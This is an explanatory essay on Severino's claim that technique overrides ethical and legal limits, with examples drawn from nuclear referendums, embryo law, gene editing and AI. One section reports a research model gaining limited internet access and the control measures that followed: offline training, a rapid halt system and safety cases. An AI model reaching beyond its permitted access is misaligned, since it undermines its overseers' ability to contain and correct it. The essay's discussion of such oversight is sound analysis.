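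The philosopher Massimo Cacciari said at a public debate in Turin in 2025 that politics must govern and direct technique (IHU, 2025). This doesn't conflict with Severino's forecast, which is about what people will do, not what they ought to do. Electorates that have rejected a technology are better evidence against him. In 1978 Austrians voted, by less than one percentage point, against starting a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country shut its last reactors in 1990. When a later government planned new ones, about 94% of those who voted in 2011 rejected the plan.

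Italy's refusal of nuclear power may not last, since the government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow it again. Italy could also give up nuclear power fairly easily because it could import electricity, much of it from France, which has many reactors. Voters have been less willing to give up a technology when they thought their safety depended on it. In 1962, at the height of the Cold War, about two thirds of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons. Switzerland never built any, and its government closed the weapons programme in 1988.

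## Can ethics, law or agreements limit technique, including artificial intelligence?

Voters usually refuse a technology because they think it is wrong or dangerous, so their refusals last only as long as such reasons persuade people. Severino thought that the only real limit is one nobody can cross. In his view, once a code of ethics has lost the indisputable truth behind it, it gives a researcher who wants something else no reason to obey.

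In *Conversazione con Emanuele Severino*, Severino traced the link between limits and power to the beginnings of human life. He told his interviewers, Oliani, Cortesi and Vigiani, that people first met the world as a barrier. They had to break through it to live, and even breathing was a way of forcing it. They took the barrier for the supreme power, called it divine, and sought an alliance with it so that their arrows would hit and their cures would work. On this account, limits restrained people because they believed something stronger than themselves backed the limits.

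By Severino's standard, ordinary prohibitions seem never to have been limits, because they forbid things people can do, such as murder, rather than things they can't, such as travel faster than light. Believers in natural law thought that people could break it but could not escape God's judgment. Severino's claim is more plausible if it means that many people have lost this belief, leaving only human penalties, which a clever or powerful offender can escape. That is a real loss, even if fallible reasons still restrain some people when no one is watching.

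### The embryo

Severino published *Sull'embrione* ("On the Embryo") in 2005, the year Italians voted on a restrictive law about assisted reproduction. Catholic defenders of such laws often relied on Aristotle's idea that the embryo is potentially a human being. Severino answered that, for Aristotle, whatever has the potential to become something also has the potential not to become it. An embryo that is only potentially human is therefore not yet human, and its potential does not prove that destroying it destroys a human being. Severino also held that the embryo's defenders and laboratory scientists share the assumption that the embryo passes from not being human to being human.

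Many Catholic philosophers would reject the first step. They hold that the embryo is already a human being with the potential to grow up, much as a newborn is a human being with the potential to talk.

Only about a quarter of voters took part in the referendum, too few for the result to count, so the law stayed in force. The Constitutional Court then struck down its limit of three embryos per treatment in 2009, its ban on donated eggs and sperm in 2014, and its exclusion of fertile couples with serious genetic diseases in 2015. Severino would expect limits to be removed one after another in this way. But the judges appealed to women's health and couples' rights rather than to the needs of science, and in 2016 they left the ban on embryo research in place.

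### A jurist's answer

The Italian jurist Natalino Irti accepted much of Severino's diagnosis but still defended the law. The two met in February 2000 at a conference in Catania, and their exchange was published in 2001 as a short book, *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica*. Irti looks back on it in the autobiography that opens a volume on his work by Gatt and Montinaro (2023). He agreed that laws rest on no eternal truth, that people produce them, wear them out and replace them like goods, and that whoever wins a conflict turns their own wishes into law. But he concluded that law is an independent will with its own purposes, which may agree or clash with those of technique.

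Severino thought that technique had rules of its own, which nothing could resist. In *Razionalità della tecnica e irrazionalità della produzione giuridica nel mercato capitalistico dell'informazione*, Colaiori (2022) compares technique to the "basic norm" of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, the assumed rule from which all others in a legal system get their validity. If the growth of technique is the basic norm, legislators only announce what has already happened.

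Irti discussed an example from the Nuremberg trials in a newspaper article that the Fondazione Bassetti quotes at length. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, produced a statement by the American admiral Chester Nimitz showing that the United States had waged the same kind of unrestricted submarine war in the Pacific. The judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the laws of submarine warfare. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that in this case a technical development had annulled a legal rule.

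Irti denied that this must always happen. He described law and politics as one power among several, able to fight biology, physics, economics and finance for control of the world, and he thought nobody could foresee the outcome.

The Nuremberg judgment supports Irti better than Speer's comment suggests. The judges found that Dönitz had broken the rules, but declined to punish him for it largely because his enemies had done the same. Aircraft and better detection had made the old rules dangerous for submarine crews to follow, but these inventions would not have stopped the court from enforcing the rules if both sides had kept them.

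Irti's position also fits Severino's premises. If only competing forces remain once truth has gone, law is one of them, and we can't use an argument about truth to predict which will win. Severino expected technique to win because the other forces need it, and courts and police do depend on databases, laboratories and weapons. But a court that relies on a forensic laboratory can still order it to close. Borders are a harder problem for Irti, because a state's law stops there and researchers can move. He knew this, and in 2001 he wrote a book about the mismatch between the territories of law and the global market.

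Another jurist, Luigi Mengoni, disagreed with both men. He held that constitutions turn objective values into fundamental rights, and that these values do not depend on anyone's will. According to Colaiori, he also thought politics had already weakened technique. Severino would count such values among the fallen immutables, as he did natural law. Constitutional rights can last even if he is right, because repealing them usually takes more votes than their opponents have.

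### Two kinds of rule

Many laws about technology are meant to help it work rather than restrain it. Cappellini (2026) recounts in *La tecnica come destino* that Italian jurists around 1900 mostly tried to fit each invention into the legal system in the way that best helped it work. They extended the law of the sea to aircraft, the law of telegraphs to telephones and the law of aqueducts to power lines, and looked to parliament for new laws when the comparisons failed. Colaiori describes a modern counterpart in Italy's electronic communications code of 2003, which bars regulators from favouring any particular technology, so companies can adopt a better one at once. Rules like these are not evidence against Severino, because they keep technique working and help it grow.

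Some Italian towns, by contrast, banned cars or set absurdly low speed limits. During debates on a 1912 law, a member of parliament complained that these towns were hostile to the innovations of science. The towns gave up a useful power, presumably for the sake of safety and quiet. Such a rule counts against Severino if people keep it even when they lose something by it. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters upheld the ban several times before accepting cars in 1925.

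A rule's wording does not always show which kind it is. A better test is whether the rule's supporters would still want it if they knew that dropping it would safely increase their power. Neither this test nor its application to gene editing and AI comes from Severino.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way the resulting person can pass on. In 1997, fifteen years before scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR, a group of European states agreed in the Oviedo Convention to forbid deliberate changes to the genes of descendants. Dozens of countries now have similar laws. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison.

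Part of this restraint is about safety. Many scientists object that editing can damage other parts of the genome, and some of them would drop the objection if the method became reliable. The convention, however, forbids heritable changes no matter how safe they are, as part of its protection of human dignity. Countries bound by it give up a power for the sake of something else, and the ban has lasted for nearly thirty years. But so far they have given up little. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and no country has gained an advantage over its rivals by editing its children.

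### Milan, 2018

Severino spoke about artificial intelligence in Milan on 12 May 2018, in a public dialogue with the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. The talks appear in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence* (Penrose, Severino and colleagues, 2022). He argued that when two scientific theories compete, the one better able to transform the world wins, so science seeks power over the world rather than undeniable truth.

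Penrose replied that he was looking for the truth about the world, according to Chen's (2024) review, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Versus Natural Intelligence*. He regarded technology as a separate matter, which grows out of scientific discoveries and can do good or harm. This describes many scientists' motives well, but science and technology are harder to separate in a company that builds AI, where the same people often do the research and the engineering.

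Severino also questioned the word "artificial". He said that the West sees the human being as something that arranges means and ends, and that this is also the definition of a machine, except that machines for the moment had no ends in view. Natural intelligence, as the West conceives it, is therefore already artificial. But he thought nobody could produce consciousness in its primary form, the appearing of the world as a whole, because whoever produced it would have to stand outside everything that appears.

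Both speakers held that no device was yet intelligent and that the prevailing approach to AI would never produce an intelligent one. Penrose argued that intelligence requires understanding, which requires consciousness, whereas computers only follow rules. He saw no danger of intelligent machines taking over the world, but the organisers, Dotti and Scardigli, report that he worried about people misusing computers.

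These views date from 2018. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Penrose had taken several of his examples of understanding from mathematics, so it is now much harder to use mathematics to distinguish people from machines. Such proofs do not settle whether the systems are conscious, but people who want to limit AI have to deal with what it can do, and a program can break into a hospital's computers without being conscious.

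### Cusano's dilemma

The philosopher Nicoletta Cusano, who directs the journal of which Severino was president, applied similar ideas to AI in an essay in *Etica e tecnica nell'era digitale* (Ferro and Taddio, 2022). She argues that a tool is meant to serve, but any restraint makes it less effective, so tools improve by becoming more independent. AI continues this development in self-driving cars and robots that operate on patients. She concludes that the more powerful a tool becomes, the less control humans have over it.

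Cusano defines ethics as caring for a place where human beings can live protected, citing an ancient root of the word that referred to a dwelling. Protecting people takes power, so ethics has always needed a powerful ally. In her account, the Greeks of Homer's time relied on the gods, the philosophers relied on reason, and people today rely on technique. This reliance on technique leads to what she calls a lethal paradox. If ethical rules are too strict, AI loses the power that people need for their protection, but if the rules are lax, AI may create a world in which machines surpass human beings instead of protecting them.

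This would be a true dilemma only if no middle level of power were acceptable, and inverse proportion does not rule one out. Suppose that power multiplied by control always equals 12. If people need at least 3 of each to be safe, any system with a power from 3 to 4 is safe. If they need at least 4 of each, no system is safe, because a power of 4 leaves control at only 3. Whether a safe middle exists therefore depends on how much power protection requires, and rivals can raise that amount. A hospital may need only modest AI to treat its patients, but much more powerful AI to defend their records against attackers who follow no rules.

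Control and power can also rise together. Cusano herself mentions skin-cancer software whose developers used only images of white skin. A rule requiring them to include other skin tones would make the software safer and better at finding melanomas. Researchers who find better ways to monitor AI can likewise increase how much power people can control. Her paradox is therefore a trade-off, though it could become a dilemma if the power people needed grew faster than their means of controlling it.

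### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI had to make such a trade-off in September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

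OpenAI's pause looks like a rule that keeps technique working. The company stopped because its control over its own tool had failed, and it resumed after eleven days with tighter safeguards. This would not have surprised Severino, since nobody can increase the power of an apparatus they cannot operate.

Keeping training off the live internet is harder to classify. It protects people outside the company and probably reduces what OpenAI's models can do. But it also protects the company from accidents that could halt its work, and the loss in capability may be small if training goes nearly as well offline. The reviews would be evidence against Severino's view if OpenAI used them to permanently withhold a model that it could control and sell, because of what the model would do to people's lives, but not if they only delayed a release until engineers had fixed a fault.

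The containment comes closer than any code of ethics to being a limit that the model cannot cross. It does not bind OpenAI in the same way, because the company's staff could reconnect the network. The containment also depends on technique, as Cusano would expect, since OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing it.

### The charge of fatalism

Severino offered no policy for limiting technique. Floriana Ferro, in her essay in Ferro and Taddio's volume, describes his answer to technique as turning one's gaze towards the eternity of every being, however slight. He did not think anyone's action would end the age of technique. A plan to end it would be another attempt to bring something out of nothing, and he blamed technique on the belief that this is possible. He told Oliani and colleagues that the will itself must necessarily fade along with that belief.

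Severino expected his forecast about technique to come true through people's choices, as rivals dropped their limits to win. The forecast is therefore not fatalist in the sense that the outcome will come whatever people do. Similarly, predicting that a heavy drinker will ruin his liver does not imply that stopping would be pointless.

The charge is stronger against his metaphysics. If everything is eternal and appears in a necessary order, then whether two states will sign a treaty is already fixed. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered a similar worry by arguing that a sick man may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, so calling the doctor is not pointless. In the same way, a treaty might be bound to appear only after negotiations. But Severino cannot fully use this answer, because he held that the will never obtains what it wants. In his view, the negotiators would be wrong to think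 they had brought about the treaty.

If two governments both treated Severino's forecast as proof that any limit on AI will fail, they would see no point in negotiating one, and the limit would fail because they expected it to.
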